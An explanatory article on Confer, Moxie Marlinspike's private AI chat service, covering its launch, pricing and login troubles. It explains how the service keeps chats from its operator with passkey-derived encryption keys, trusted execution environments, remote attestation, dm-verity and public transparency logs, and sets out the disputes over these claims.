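# Confer, Moxie Marlinspike's private AI chat: how it works and what is disputed

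## What Confer is and what its launch promised

Confer is an AI chat service in which a large language model replies to a person's questions, much as with ChatGPT or Claude. With most chatbots, the operator, meaning whoever runs the service and its servers, can read every message. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, built Confer so that its operator would not be able to read messages, and published its code as open source.

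Moxie Marlinspike is the pseudonym of an American cryptographer and entrepreneur. He co-founded the non-profit foundation behind the messaging app Signal and was the first chief executive of its operating company, until January 2022. He and Trevor Perrin developed the Signal Protocol, which the app uses to encrypt messages. Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)* (2026), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, lists WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Skype among the services that adopted the protocol.

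Marlinspike complains that chatbots feel private but mostly aren't. Gizmodo's *Signal’s Founder Turns His Attention to AI’s Privacy Problem* summarises his argument that Signal looks like a one-to-one conversation and is one, while a chatbot looks like a private journal but can be read by the company behind it and sometimes used for training. People type keywords into a search engine, but they think aloud with a chatbot, so the record includes their doubts and habits of reasoning as well as their questions. Marlinspike worries that advertisers will eventually use that record. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he compared the usual chatbot to "a huge group chat" when speaking to Cowen in October 2026. The comparison has some factual basis, since Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had reported a month before that interview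 that contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations.

### December or January

Reports give two dates for the launch. Marlinspike published his first posts about Confer in December 2025. In January 2026 he posted about private inference, his term for running a model so that the operator can't read the question or the answer. Readers of Hacker News, a programmers' forum, discussed the post in a thread also titled *Private Inference*. On 13 January, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026) introduced Confer to a large technical readership, and other outlets covered it over the next two weeks.

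Sources differ on when Confer launched. TechCrunch's *Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT* and Gülen's *Signal co-founder launches privacy-focused AI service Confer* (2026), both published in January, give December. AI Productivity's *Signal Creator Moxie Marlinspike Will Bring Encrypted AI Chat to Meta* gives January. Neither date is really wrong, because Confer seems to have opened gradually. Marlinspike went public with it in December 2025, but in mid-January Goodin was still describing him in Ars Technica as "trialing" it. Marlinspike explained the server side in January 2026, which is also when most people first heard of Confer.

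### The service as a user meets it

At launch, Confer ran only in a web browser, at confer.to (Johannsen, 2026, *Confer is an AI chatbot with end-to-end encryption*). Users had to log in, and the earliest could do so only with a Google account. A participant in *Confer*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, found this "kind of ironic" for a private AI chat. Confer soon added registration by email.

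The next step was a passkey, a login secret stored on the user's device or in a password manager and unlocked with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Confer also derives encryption keys from the passkey, and not every password manager supported this. One person in the thread, using Firefox and the Bitwarden password manager on a Mac, could not get in, while others succeeded with Proton Pass. Confer later offered a recovery code to people who did not want to set up a passkey straight away.

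According to a price list copied by forum users, guests got 20 messages a day, five active chats and a "basic" model for free. Members paid $34.99 a month, after a two-day trial, for unlimited messages and chats and "advanced" models. TechCrunch gives the same limits and rounds the price to $35. Johannsen, writing on 26 January, reports 25 free messages a day, with five chats and two folders. Either Confer raised the allowance during the month or one of the counts is wrong, though the figure of 20 is better supported.

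Confer did not name the models it had chosen. TechCrunch describes a set of open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Someone with a powerful enough computer can download Google's Gemma, for example, and use it at home without Google seeing the questions. Confer depends on such models because it has to load them onto machines it has set up itself. Heise's article *Confer* mentions Meta's Llama, Gemma and a model from the French company Mistral, but only as guesses.

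Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* gives a better clue about which model the free version used. The foundation warned that the free version might decline some questions, such as ones that censors in China would block, and added that the paid version offered alternatives. The free version therefore probably ran on a Chinese model, at least when the foundation tried it, and none of Heise's three candidates is Chinese. This matters to users because answers can be slanted or missing even when the chat is private.

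Another forum participant searched Confer's published code for names and found vLLM, a common program for running language models; Together.ai, a company that hosts them; and Tavily, a web search service. The participant admitted to not being a developer, and a name in the code shows only that a programmer provided for the service at some point, not which messages, if any, went to those companies.

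Confer has since added an iPhone app, which is free with in-app purchases. Its App Store page lists file attachments, photos, folders with their own instructions and a memory that carries over from one chat to the next (Confer, 2026). The $35 price and the message limits are launch figures and may be out of date by the end of 2026. In a March post, Marlinspike announced that Confer's technology would also go into Meta's AI products, while Confer itself would "operate as an independent entity" (quoted in Muffett, *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*). He was still running Confer in October, when he told Cowen that only users could read their chats and that he could not.

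### Three claims

The app page sums up Confer's promise about its users' chats in one line: "we can't read them, train on them, or hand them over". Each of these three claims could fail for a different reason.

The page's promise about reading covers chat history, folders, memories and attachments, all of which Confer stores. Only the user holds the keys that protect this material, so a copy of Confer's database should be useless to anyone who has it, including Confer. The keys on the user's phone don't protect a chat during the few seconds when the model is working on it, so Confer needs a separate protection for that time. If either protection fails, the operator can read the user's data.

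Confer's claim that it cannot train on users' conversations follows from its claim that it cannot read them, since an operator without the text has nothing to train on. Any chatbot company can promise not to train on its customers' conversations, but an ordinary service still has them and may later change its privacy policy. If Confer's claim is true, a new privacy policy alone would not make training possible.

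The claim about handing over data matters most to people such as a journalist's source or someone going through a divorce. Goodin lists law enforcement among the parties who cannot read the data. If the police demand stored chats, Confer should have only encrypted data to give them. But a court might ask for something else, such as a change to the software, and encrypting the stored files would not prevent that.

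The claim also covers only content. In its App Store entry, Confer declares that it may collect contact information and identifiers and link them to the user's identity. Ars Technica reported that, as with Signal, nobody could tie a Confer user to a real-world identity through an email address, an IP address or other details. That goes further than Confer's one-line promise, and it is hard to reconcile with either the App Store entry or a sign-up form that asks for a Google account or an email address.

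### Why a chatbot is harder to encrypt than a messenger

Marlinspike had already solved a similar problem with Signal, which raises the question of why he could not reuse that solution. Signal relies on end-to-end encryption, which only the parties to a conversation can undo. If a woman messages her sister about a biopsy result, her phone encrypts the message, Signal's servers pass it along still encrypted, and her sister's phone decrypts it. Signal's staff cannot read the message on the servers. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains that this approach assumes that what is at each end of a conversation is private to the people taking part.

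This works because a messenger's server only needs to know where a message is going. It can deliver the message without knowing what is in it.

A chatbot's server needs more than that. When somebody asks what to cook with leeks and eggs, the model has to process those words to produce a recipe. Engineers use the word "inference" for running a trained model on a prompt to get a response. In nearly all computing, data must be readable while the machine works on it, and Confer is no exception. Its servers decrypt the question, the model answers it, and the servers encrypt the answer before sending it back. The server is therefore one end of the encrypted conversation, where a messaging app would have a second phone.

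Calling this end-to-end encryption is awkward because a browser already encrypts its connection to ChatGPT, and only the browser and OpenAI's servers can decrypt it. If a server can count as an end, ChatGPT is end-to-end encrypted too, and the term no longer means anything. Some people in the Privacy Guides thread made this argument. One complained that Confer was misusing the term as marketing, since the protection it uses, known in the industry as "confidential computing", is different from end-to-end encryption. Another would allow the term only for homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, which Confer does not use. Confer's claim to end-to-end encryption depends on whether its own staff are unable to see the data on the server.

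Confer does this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the chip isolates so that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read what runs inside. As Gizmodo quotes Marlinspike, "The host machine provides CPU, memory, and power" but has no access to the TEE's memory. Sceptics still have grounds for doubt, because the machine's owner has physical access to it and may try to break the isolation.

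Users cannot inspect a remote server themselves, and anyone can claim that a server contains a trusted execution environment (TEE) running trustworthy software. Remote attestation lets a TEE prove which code it runs to a distant client, the web page or app that encrypts and decrypts the user's messages. The hardware signs a statement that includes a short fingerprint of the code. Comparing that fingerprint with published ones identifies the code, but someone still has to examine the code to determine whether it is trustworthy.

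Attestation can establish that a server is running a particular program, but somebody still has to read the program and decide whether it keeps messages private. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says that people "with the know-how" can check the server's code against the public project. At launch, this was difficult even for them. One forum participant who was interested in the idea looked for details but found almost no documentation and few comments in the code, and wrote that the project would probably have been dismissed without Marlinspike's name on it.

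## How Confer encrypts stored chats with a passkey

Confer stores each user's chat history on its servers so that users can start a chat on a laptop and reread it on a phone. Most web services that sync data also hold the encryption keys. They may encrypt the stored files, which helps if a disk is stolen, but they can decrypt them at any time. Confer leaves the keys with the user, so each device they use for Confer needs the same keys.

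A phone app can create a key and keep it for years. A web page can't store one as reliably, because people clear their browser data, and a key stored in one browser isn't available on a second machine. The traditional solution is a passphrase, from which the browser always computes the same key. But anyone who copies the encrypted files can guess a short passphrase, and a long one discourages people from signing up or is later forgotten.

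### From a passkey to an encryption key

Marlinspike's published solution is to derive the encryption key from the user's passkey. Websites normally use passkeys only for logging in. As the security firm Trail of Bits explained in *The cryptography behind passkeys*, a passkey is a pair of keys for digital signatures. The website stores the public key. The private key is held by an authenticator, which can be software or hardware, such as Apple's iCloud Keychain, a password manager or a USB security key. At login, the website sends a random challenge and the authenticator signs it with the private key. The authenticator will use a passkey only on the site that created it, so a fake Confer page can't use a passkey made for Confer.

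For the encryption key, Confer relies on the PRF extension, an optional part of WebAuthn, the web standard for passkeys. The signature can't serve as the key, because the website receives it and Confer would then have the key.

A pseudorandom function (PRF) takes a secret key and an input, and always gives the same output for the same pair. Someone without the key who has seen the outputs for many inputs of their choice still has no practical way to tell them from random numbers or to predict the next one. In *Encrypting Files with Passkeys and age*, Filippo Valsorda suggests thinking of a PRF as a keyed hash.

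Confer's web page supplies the input, which cryptographers call a salt, and the authenticator supplies the secret. The derivation usually looks like this, where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end:

```
x        = SHA-256("WebAuthn PRF" ‖ 0x00 ‖ salt)
root key = HMAC-SHA-256(k, x)
subkey   = KDF(root key, label)
```

The browser computes the first line. The W3C standard *Web Authentication* (2026) prescribes the fixed words and the zero byte so that a website cannot obtain outputs that the operating system itself uses. The authenticator computes the second line only after the user unlocks the passkey, using k, a random 32-byte secret specific to this passkey. The secret stays in the authenticator, and the browser receives the 32-byte result as the root key.

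KDF on the third line is a key derivation function, which makes separate keys for separate purposes from one root key. The browser encrypts the history with these subkeys and uploads only ciphertext. Heise's article *Confer* also reports that the subkeys stay on the device. Trail of Bits recommends deriving subkeys from one root key over taking several root keys from one passkey.

Under the W3C standard, the login response that a browser prepares for the server includes the PRF output. W3C notes that a site may have to remove this output before sending the response, because otherwise it would upload the key it meant to keep off its server. Users therefore depend on the code of Confer's page, which Confer itself serves, to keep the key from Confer.

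The choice of salt matters less, but Lundberg (2026), who works for the security-key maker Yubico, advised another developer against using a constant one. A constant salt would let someone with a few seconds of access to the authenticator collect the output and keep it until they got hold of the encrypted data. Varying the salt also lets a service replace old keys. W3C allows two salts in one login for this purpose, so the browser can decrypt data with the old key and re-encrypt it with the new one.

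### Earlier uses of the technique

The idea is several years older than Confer. *Intent to Ship* (Langley, 2020) proposed adding the extension to Chrome so that websites could derive secret keys "used to encrypt user data". In January 2023, Langley asked W3C's reviewers to look at the extension, again saying that its purpose was to decrypt data. Matthew Miller published sample code for encrypting data in the browser that same month. That June, a developer, stephen, pointed to Miller's code in *Proposal/discussion* and listed end-to-end encryption as one of the extension's core uses.

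Working products followed. The password manager Bitwarden lets people unlock their vaults this way, as Shic describes in *PRF WebAuthn and its role in passkeys*, and Valsorda built it into a file encryption tool. Marlinspike's contribution was to apply it to AI chats, in a service for people who don't know what key derivation is. Confer went public about eight months before W3C finalized this version of WebAuthn in August 2026.

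### One chat on two devices

Suppose a woman asks Confer on her MacBook whether she should leave her job, then rereads the answer on her iPhone that evening. Apple's password manager holds her passkey and syncs it between the two devices.

| Step | On her devices | On Confer's server |
|---|---|---|
| She signs up on the laptop | Apple's manager creates the passkey | Her account details, the passkey's public key and its identifier |
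| She unlocks Confer with a fingerprint | The browser receives the root key and derives the subkeys | The same records, and no encryption key |
| The laptop saves the chat | The browser encrypts it and uploads the result | Also the ciphertext, with its size and the time it arrived |
| The passkey reaches the phone | Apple's service copies it | Nothing new |
| She opens Confer on the phone | The phone derives the same keys, downloads the ciphertext and decrypts it | The same ciphertext as before |

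The table leaves out the live exchange with the model, for which Confer has a separate encrypted channel.

The phone derives the same root key only if it uses the same salt, so the salt must be either built into Confer's client or sent by the server at login. Confer can know the salt without harm to the user, because computing the root key also requires the passkey's secret.

Syncing a passkey between two Apple devices is easy, but the passkey doesn't sync automatically if the laptop and phone use different password managers. Martin Shelton warns Confer's users about this in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?*. The operating system, browser and password manager may each offer to store the passkey, and people lose track of where it went. Shelton had the most success creating passkeys on a phone and then using the phone to log in on other devices.

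### Who could not get in

The PRF extension works only if the authenticator, the operating system and the browser all support it, so a passkey that works for logging in elsewhere can still fail at Confer. Early users saw an error page listing what they needed, which was a recent version of Chrome, Firefox or Edge and a device with something like Face ID or Windows Hello. One of them was using Firefox 140 on Debian Linux. The listed minimum was Firefox 139, so the problem was probably that the computer had no suitable authenticator.

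Bitwarden's users had the most trouble. In a thread on the company's forum, *Encryption key support for Confer.to / supporting PRF Encryption with Passkey storage*, one person tried Confer with Chrome on Windows 11. Bitwarden stored the passkey, but it could not produce PRF outputs. A YubiKey, a USB security key, worked on the same computer. Another participant failed with Edge. They mentioned a claim on Reddit that Bitwarden worked on an iPhone, but the first person doubted it. Bitwarden had built PRF into its own vault but did not reliably offer it to other websites.

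Windows Hello could not return PRF outputs until an update in February 2026, according to *Passkeys & WebAuthn PRF for End-to-End Encryption (2026)* (Delitz, 2025), a guide that the passkey company Corbado keeps up to date. Confer's error page already recommended Windows Hello before that update.

In the Privacy Guides thread *Confer*, one participant, who used GrapheneOS (a privacy-focused version of Android) without Google's services, found only one browser that worked. Another had given up on their YubiKeys because the keys were not the fingerprint model. That participant may have been mistaken, since Yubico's *A Developer’s Guide to Deriving Keys with WebAuthn PRF and YubiKeys* lists the whole YubiKey 5 series as suitable.

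PRF support had improved considerably by August 2026. In Delitz's tests, Apple's and Google's password managers worked, as did 1Password and Proton Pass, while Dashlane and NordPass returned nothing. Bitwarden still varied by platform, succeeding in every attempt on Linux with Firefox, 29% on Android, and none on iPhones with Safari. These percentages are rough because they come from small numbers of volunteers. Delitz advises developers to check what their users have before making a core feature depend on PRF. Confer made it a core feature, which locked out some of the privacy-minded people most likely to want the service because they had chosen an independent password manager.

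After Confer added email registration, a participant in the Privacy Guides thread questioned why it needed an address when the passkey could identify the user. Another guessed that the address was there to prevent abuse of the free tier. An intruder who takes over a user's email or Google account may get into the Confer account, but can't decrypt the chat history without the passkey.

### Losing the passkey

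If the passkey is lost, k is lost with it, and nobody can compute the root key again, including Confer's staff, who never had it. The user would lose the stored chats and everything else encrypted with those keys, but could presumably keep the account and start again with an empty history.

Tim Cappalli, one of the editors of the WebAuthn standard, thinks this risk is a reason not to use the technique. Cappalli's post, *Please, please, please stop using passkeys for encrypting user data*, describes a hypothetical user named Erika who encrypts a messaging app's backups with a passkey. Months later, while tidying up the password manager, Erika deletes the passkey because it no longer seems to have a purpose. The next time Erika gets a new phone, the photos of dead relatives in the backup cannot be recovered. Nothing on the deletion screens that Cappalli shows from Apple, Google and Bitwarden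 would have alerted Erika to this loss. Miller, who had published the sample code three years earlier, reviewed the post.

Any service that has no copy of the key will leave some people locked out. Cappalli's objection to passkeys is stronger than that, because users may not realize what losing one means. Somebody who sets a passphrase for a backup knows that it matters, but a passkey looks like a way to log in, which people expect to be able to replace. If services insist on using PRF, Cappalli wants them to warn users when they switch it on and to publish a page explaining what the passkey protects. Cappalli also wants password managers to warn users before deleting such a passkey. Losing AI chats will hurt most people less than losing family photos, though Confer also stores files and memories.

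Confer later added a recovery code that lets users in without a passkey. To open the chat history on a new device, the code must either contain key material or unlock a stored copy of the key. Tinfoil's software uses the second approach with passkeys. One key encrypts the content, a key derived from the passkey encrypts that content key, and the server stores the encrypted content key. A service built this way could also encrypt copies of the content key with a second passkey or a code, so a user who lost one could still get in with another. The drawback of a code is that the user has to keep it somewhere safe, as with the long passphrase that passkeys were supposed to replace.

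### Trusting the company that syncs the passkey

Syncing the passkey protects against a broken or stolen phone, but makes the user depend on another company. Valsorda describes iCloud Keychain as end-to-end encrypted, but the user has to trust that it is, and that the software on the device doesn't leak the secret. An attacker who obtained the passkey would still need the ciphertext, which Confer sends to anyone who logs in to the account.

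Trail of Bits also considers the recovery process a weak point. If a company can restore passkeys for a customer who has lost every device, an impostor can try to get them by posing as that customer. The company could also ban the user or delete the passkeys by mistake. Some services let family members share passkeys.

Software bugs are another danger. Delitz reports that early versions of iOS 18 had bugs that could destroy data when an iPhone supplied the passkey for a login on another device. Apple fixed them in version 18.4. In *Reply to same passkey synced on 2 devices generate different prf outputs*, a post on Apple's developer forum, someone testing a bitcoin wallet reported that two iPhones with the same synced passkey gave different outputs for the same salt. This is a single report about a different app. If the same thing happened between a Confer user's laptop and phone, the phone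 would derive the wrong root key and could not decrypt chats encrypted on the laptop.

A user who doesn't want to trust a company to sync their passkey can keep it on a hardware key. Trail of Bits rates hardware keys as more secure, but they typically have no backup, so a user who loses one also loses their chat history unless there is another way to recover the encryption keys.

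## How Confer runs the model where its operator cannot read

The passkey's keys cannot protect a chat while the model is processing it, so Confer relies on a TEE for that stage. Marlinspike's January 2026 post on private inference describes the process. The client encrypts each message so that only a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual computer inside a TEE, can decrypt it. Before sending anything, the client requires proof of what software that machine is running.

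On an ordinary cloud server, a program called a hypervisor splits the hardware among several virtual machines, and whoever controls the hypervisor can read all their memory. With a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory using a key the hypervisor doesn't have. The hypervisor can still pause or shut down the virtual machine, but it can read the memory only as ciphertext. Someone with physical access to the inside of the server has other ways to try to read the memory.

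Older TEEs, such as the Intel SGX enclaves that Signal uses, suit one small program. A confidential virtual machine has room for Linux and ordinary software, so Confer can run a language model without rewriting the program that serves it. But it also contains much more code in which a mistake could expose a prompt. In *attested noise protocol for low tcb trusted execution environments* (2025), a talk at the open-source developer conference FOSDEM, two Google DeepMind engineers used the same kind of handshake as Confer but wanted a TEE with little code to trust.

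### What is inside the virtual machine

Confer publishes a repository with the recipe for the virtual machine's disk image. According to openinertia's *Confer Image*, a copy of that repository that may lag behind the original, the image contains a minimal Ubuntu 24.04 operating system, NVIDIA's drivers, vLLM and a Java runtime. The drivers let the system use the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. vLLM runs the model, and the Java runtime runs Confer's proxy, the program that handles the encrypted connection with the client.

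Other private inference services have a similar layout. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a proxy inside the TEE that decrypts each request and passes it to the model server. Both programs therefore handle the unencrypted prompt, and privacy depends on neither of them logging it or sending it elsewhere.

Some of the software Confer runs on is closed source, although Ars Technica reported that all of it is open source and that users can verify it. NVIDIA publishes the source of the part of its driver that runs in the Linux kernel, but not of the CUDA libraries that vLLM needs to use the GPU. Outsiders can still confirm which version of those libraries Confer installed.

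### One question, from the laptop to the model and back

Suppose the woman with the MacBook asks Confer whether she should request a raise before she resigns. Her browser already has an ordinary encrypted connection to Confer's website. Confer's web servers, or a company working for Confer, decrypt the traffic on that connection, and code on a web page cannot access its keys. Confer's client therefore sets up a second encrypted channel inside the first, and this one ends at the confidential virtual machine.

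For this channel Confer uses Noise, a framework for designing cryptographic handshakes by Trevor Perrin, Marlinspike's partner on the Signal Protocol. A handshake lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that other people can watch. Its core is a Diffie–Hellman exchange:

```
client:           picks a secret number a, sends A = g^a
virtual machine:  picks a secret number b, sends B = g^b
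both:             compute S = B^a = A^b = g^(ab)
```

Here g is public. Computing A from a is easy, but in the mathematical groups cryptographers choose, nobody knows a practical way to get from A back to a with today's computers. An eavesdropper who records A and B cannot work out S. The client and the virtual machine each compute S and derive their session keys from it.

The exchange alone doesn't prove that B came from the virtual machine rather than from an ordinary server the operator controls. The virtual machine's reply therefore includes a quote, which is a statement, signed by the processor, about the machine's software. The client checks the quote and, if anything is wrong, stops before the question leaves the laptop.

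If the quote passes, the client encrypts the question with a session key and sends it. Confer's web servers and the hypervisor handle only ciphertext. The proxy decrypts the question inside the virtual machine and passes it to vLLM, which splits the text into tokens (short pieces of words) and uses the GPU to compute the answer one token at a time. The proxy encrypts the answer and sends it back. The client decrypts it on the laptop, then encrypts the exchange with a key derived from the passkey and uploads it for storage.

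Marlinspike calls language models "fundamentally stateless" in a passage that a commenter copied into the Hacker News thread preserved on frontpage. They keep nothing from one request to the next, so a chatbot has to give the model the earlier conversation again with each new question. Confer stores only ciphertext and can't supply that conversation itself, so presumably the client decrypts the history and sends it through the Noise channel along with the question.

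Web search is an exception to this. One person in the thread asked Confer's model what it could do, and it answered that it could search the web. A search company has to receive queries in readable form, so any words from the chat that the model puts in a query leave the protected machine.

### What the client checks before it sends

The client first checks the signature on the quote. Each processor that supports confidential virtual machines has a signing key, which the manufacturer certifies. An operator could write a program that imitates a TEE and reports whatever measurement the client expects, but the client would reject it because the operator could not produce the manufacturer's certificate for its signing key. The user therefore has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

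A valid signature doesn't show that the quote came from the machine at the other end of the connection. An operator could keep one genuine confidential virtual machine running, request a quote from it, and forward the quote from an ordinary server that held the secret number b. The client would accept the quote and send its question to the wrong computer. To prevent this, the virtual machine includes its public handshake key in the quote, and the client compares it with the key it received during the handshake. The ordinary server could forward that key too, but couldn't compute the session keys without the matching secret number.

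*Confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), written for solstone, a journal app that also sends work to a TEE, compares how several services make this link. Apple, Tinfoil and Privatemode, like Confer, name a key in the evidence. Solstone's machine also signs a second statement over a value from the live connection, which ties the evidence to that session as well as to the key.

Finally, the client checks that the measurement, a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with, matches a release in Confer's transparency log. Without this check, the operator could use a genuine TEE and a genuine key to run a proxy that saved every prompt, and the chip would protect that proxy just as it protects the published one.

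jer and extro describe some checks that are missing from Marlinspike's list. Their client reads the version of the processor's firmware from the chip's certificate and refuses anything below a minimum, because old firmware may have known holes. They also admit that nothing in their evidence shows whose machine it is or where it stands. The same is true of Confer's three checks. A genuine chip in a stranger's basement would pass if it ran the published image. That would do a stranger little good unless they could also break into the chip, but the user has no way to tell the two places apart.

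### How one number covers every file

A disk image of several gigabytes is too large to hash each time somebody connects. The measurement, taken when the virtual machine starts, covers much less data, and Confer extends it to the rest of the system with dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature.

dm-verity divides a file system into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and works from a tree of hashes. The build software hashes every block, then hashes groups of those hashes together, and repeats this until one hash is left at the top, the root hash. Confer's build software writes the root hash into the kernel command line, a short text of settings that Linux reads as it starts. openinertia's copy of the repository confirms that the virtual machine's measurement includes this command line.

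A toy version with four blocks shows how one byte affects the measurement. Each block has two bytes, and the hash of a pair (x, y) is the remainder when 3x + 5y is divided by 97. The last row shows the hash of the root and the number 10, which stands for the rest of the command line.

| | Published image | One byte altered |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | (12, 40) → 42 | (12, 40) → 42 |
| Block 2 | (7, 55) → 5 | (7, 55) → 5 |
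| Block 3 | (30, 8) → 33 | (30, 9) → 38 |
| Block 4 | (21, 64) → 92 | (21, 64) → 92 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | (42, 5) → 54 | (42, 5) → 54 |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | (33, 92) → 74 | (38, 92) → 89 |
| Root hash | (54, 74) → 47 | (54, 89) → 25 |
| Measurement | (47, 10) → 94 | (25, 10) → 28 |

If an operator changes the 8 in block 3 to a 9 and rebuilds the tree, the measurement becomes 28. The log lists 94, so the client does not send the question.

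The operator might instead change the byte and leave the old root hash, 47, in the command line. The measurement is still 94, so the client accepts it. But the kernel checks each block against the tree when it reads it from the disk. For block 3 it computes 38, but the tree has 33, so the read fails. Changing the 33 to 38 only moves the mismatch up a level, to the 74. At the top, the operator would have to change the 47, and that would change the measurement.

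With this toy hash, anyone could find a different pair of bytes with the same result and substitute it for the original. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output.

The kernel checks each block when it reads it, so the machine doesn't have to hash the whole disk at startup. A 10-gigabyte file system has roughly 2.6 million blocks, but with 128 hashes in each group the tree has only four levels, so the kernel has few hashes to check between any block and the root.

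The kernel does this checking, so the measurement also has to cover the kernel and the initial ramdisk, a small set of files that Linux uses before it opens the main disk. Otherwise an operator could install a kernel that ignored failed checks. Confer's build produces files for the kernel, the ramdisk, the root file system and the command line, but not the virtual machine's firmware, which runs before the kernel. The chip measures the firmware as well, so anyone who wants to recompute Confer's full measurement needs to get the firmware elsewhere.

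A measurement describes what the machine started with. If an attacker later exploits a bug in vLLM to change the program in memory, the measurement stays the same. jer and extro make this point about solstone, where the assurance that the machine keeps nothing "rests on the build".

### Rebuilding the image from its source

A matching measurement proves that the server runs a certain image. But people read the source code, not the image, and the build process that turns one into the other could add something the source doesn't contain. Confer therefore makes its build reproducible, so anyone can download the source, repeat the build and get the same image, bit for bit, with the same measurement.

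Most software doesn't produce the same hash every time it is built. A compiler may write the date into its output, two computers may list the same files in a different order, or the build may download a newer version of a package than it did the day before. Any of these changes the hash. To avoid this, Confer uses Nix, which fixes the exact version of every build tool by its hash so that everybody builds with the same ones, and mkosi, which assembles the Linux image. The procedure in the repository takes two commands, one to enter the Nix environment and one to build.

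Flashbots, which builds images for Intel's TEEs, describes two ways of doing so in *Beyond Yocto*. Tools like Yocto compile everything from source, which gives the most control but slows development. Other tools assemble packages that a Linux distribution has already compiled, which is faster but makes the result depend on outsiders. Confer's image is based on Ubuntu, so it belongs to the second group. Rebuilding the image confirms that Confer included Ubuntu's packages unchanged, but not that Ubuntu compiled them honestly. A backdoor in those packages, though, would threaten far more people than Confer's users.

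### Why the releases go into a public log

Ars Technica reports that Confer signs each release and publishes it in a transparency log. Such a log makes a secret release hard to hide. If Confer only posted each measurement on its website, it could show one person a different list from everybody else's, with a measurement for a special version that saved that person's chats.

Marlinspike's post doesn't name the log. One well-known log is Rekor, part of the Sigstore project. ADMIN Magazine describes Rekor as a public record of signing events that nobody can rewrite. Such logs use a tree of hashes much like dm-verity's, with releases instead of disk blocks. The root hash changes when the log's keeper adds an entry, and the keeper can prove that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. If the keeper deletes or alters an entry, that proof fails for anyone who saved an earlier root.

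The client has to check that a release is in the log and that Confer signed it. Azmenak, a commenter in the frontpage copy of the Hacker News thread who had worked on trusted computing for cryptocurrencies, explained why both checks are needed. A client that accepted "anything in the log" would also accept an attacker's release, since the attacker could sign and publish one too. Confer therefore still decides what runs on its servers, but it has to leave a public record of each decision. A malicious release from Confer could still work until somebody noticed it.

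Solstone instead builds the acceptable measurements into the app that users install, so its makers can't change what the app accepts without sending everyone a new version. They plan to add a public log that the app checks, but don't have one yet. Their method can leave a flawed image in service, as jer and extro disclose. When they introduced a new image in November 2026 to fix two security flaws, the old one kept running while users updated their apps. A log lets a service like Confer replace its image without waiting for users. But the service needs a rule for retiring old releases, because a vulnerable version from last spring is still in the log and its measurement is still valid.

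Another commenter, kfreds, noted that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI features for iPhones on Apple's servers, already combined attestation, reproducible builds and a log.

### Keys that last for one session

If Confer's client encrypted every message to one permanent key, someone who had recorded a user's encrypted traffic since 2026 and stole that key in 2028 could read all of it. The Noise handshake prevents this by providing forward secrecy. The client and the virtual machine choose new secret numbers for each session and delete them afterwards. Without one of those numbers, a thief cannot compute the session's shared secret, even with the virtual machine's long-term key.

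Ars Technica attributed Confer's forward secrecy to the passkey, whose 32 bytes of key material supposedly allow the key to change regularly. In his post, Marlinspike attributes it to the session keys, which fits the design better because the passkey's secret stays the same for as long as the passkey exists.

Forward secrecy protects recorded traffic, but Confer also stores the same conversation, encrypted with keys derived from the passkey. A thief who obtained the passkey and the stored files could read the old chats without the traffic. Forward secrecy therefore helps most with chats that the user has deleted, provided that Confer does delete them.

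"Noise Pipes", the variant Marlinspike names, also has a shortened handshake for clients that remember the server's key from an earlier visit. It lets them send data in their first message, with weaker forward secrecy for that message. Confer's client probably uses the full handshake, at least the first time, since it waits for the quote before it sends the question.

A large quantum computer could recover the private key a from the public key A and so defeat forward secrecy for traffic recorded earlier. jer and extro list this as an open gap in their service. Standard Noise handshakes have the same weakness, and Confer's would too unless Marlinspike has added protection against it.

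### The model itself

In January, an anonymous participant in the frontpage copy of the thread read the image's code and reported that the measurement seemed to omit the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The weights appeared to load from a separate disk without dm-verity. If so, the operator could replace the model without the client detecting it.

The commenter thought this probably didn't threaten privacy, as long as the file format for the weights could not contain executable code. Some older formats can. The more likely harm is that an operator or intruder could substitute a model that gave slanted advice about a medicine or an election, and every check would still pass. Confer also didn't name its models at launch, so users had nothing to compare the answers with.

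This claim comes from one comment by an unnamed reader, who allowed that Confer might authenticate the model elsewhere in its software. Confer may also have changed the code since. Tinfoil (2025) describes a client that checks both the weights and the code against published values, so the gap is not inherent in the technology. Confer could do something similar by giving the second disk its own hash tree and adding that tree's root hash to the command line. Leaving the weights out lets the operator offer a new model without building and publishing a new image.

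### Which chips

Confer hasn't published which processor it uses. The repository mentions neither Intel nor AMD, and commenters who assumed Intel were guessing. For confidential computing with its H100 GPU, NVIDIA lists AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Sapphire Rapids, but that list is some years old and newer chips have since come out.

The image contains NVIDIA's drivers, which shows that Confer uses an NVIDIA GPU but not which one. One commenter in the Hacker News thread said the TEE consisted of a processor and an H100, but gave no source, and Confer hasn't confirmed it.

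A TEE in the processor alone would not be enough, because both the processor and the GPU need protection. The processor handles the readable prompt when preparing it for the GPU, which then multiplies matrices made from that text. A sceptic in the same thread objected that Confer's protection does not cover the GPU. That would be a serious flaw with an ordinary GPU, but Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes the H100 as the first GPU with confidential computing, in a mode that isolates the entire chip, including its memory. NVIDIA's driver and firmware encrypt data travelling between the processor and the GPU, without changes to the program that runs the model.

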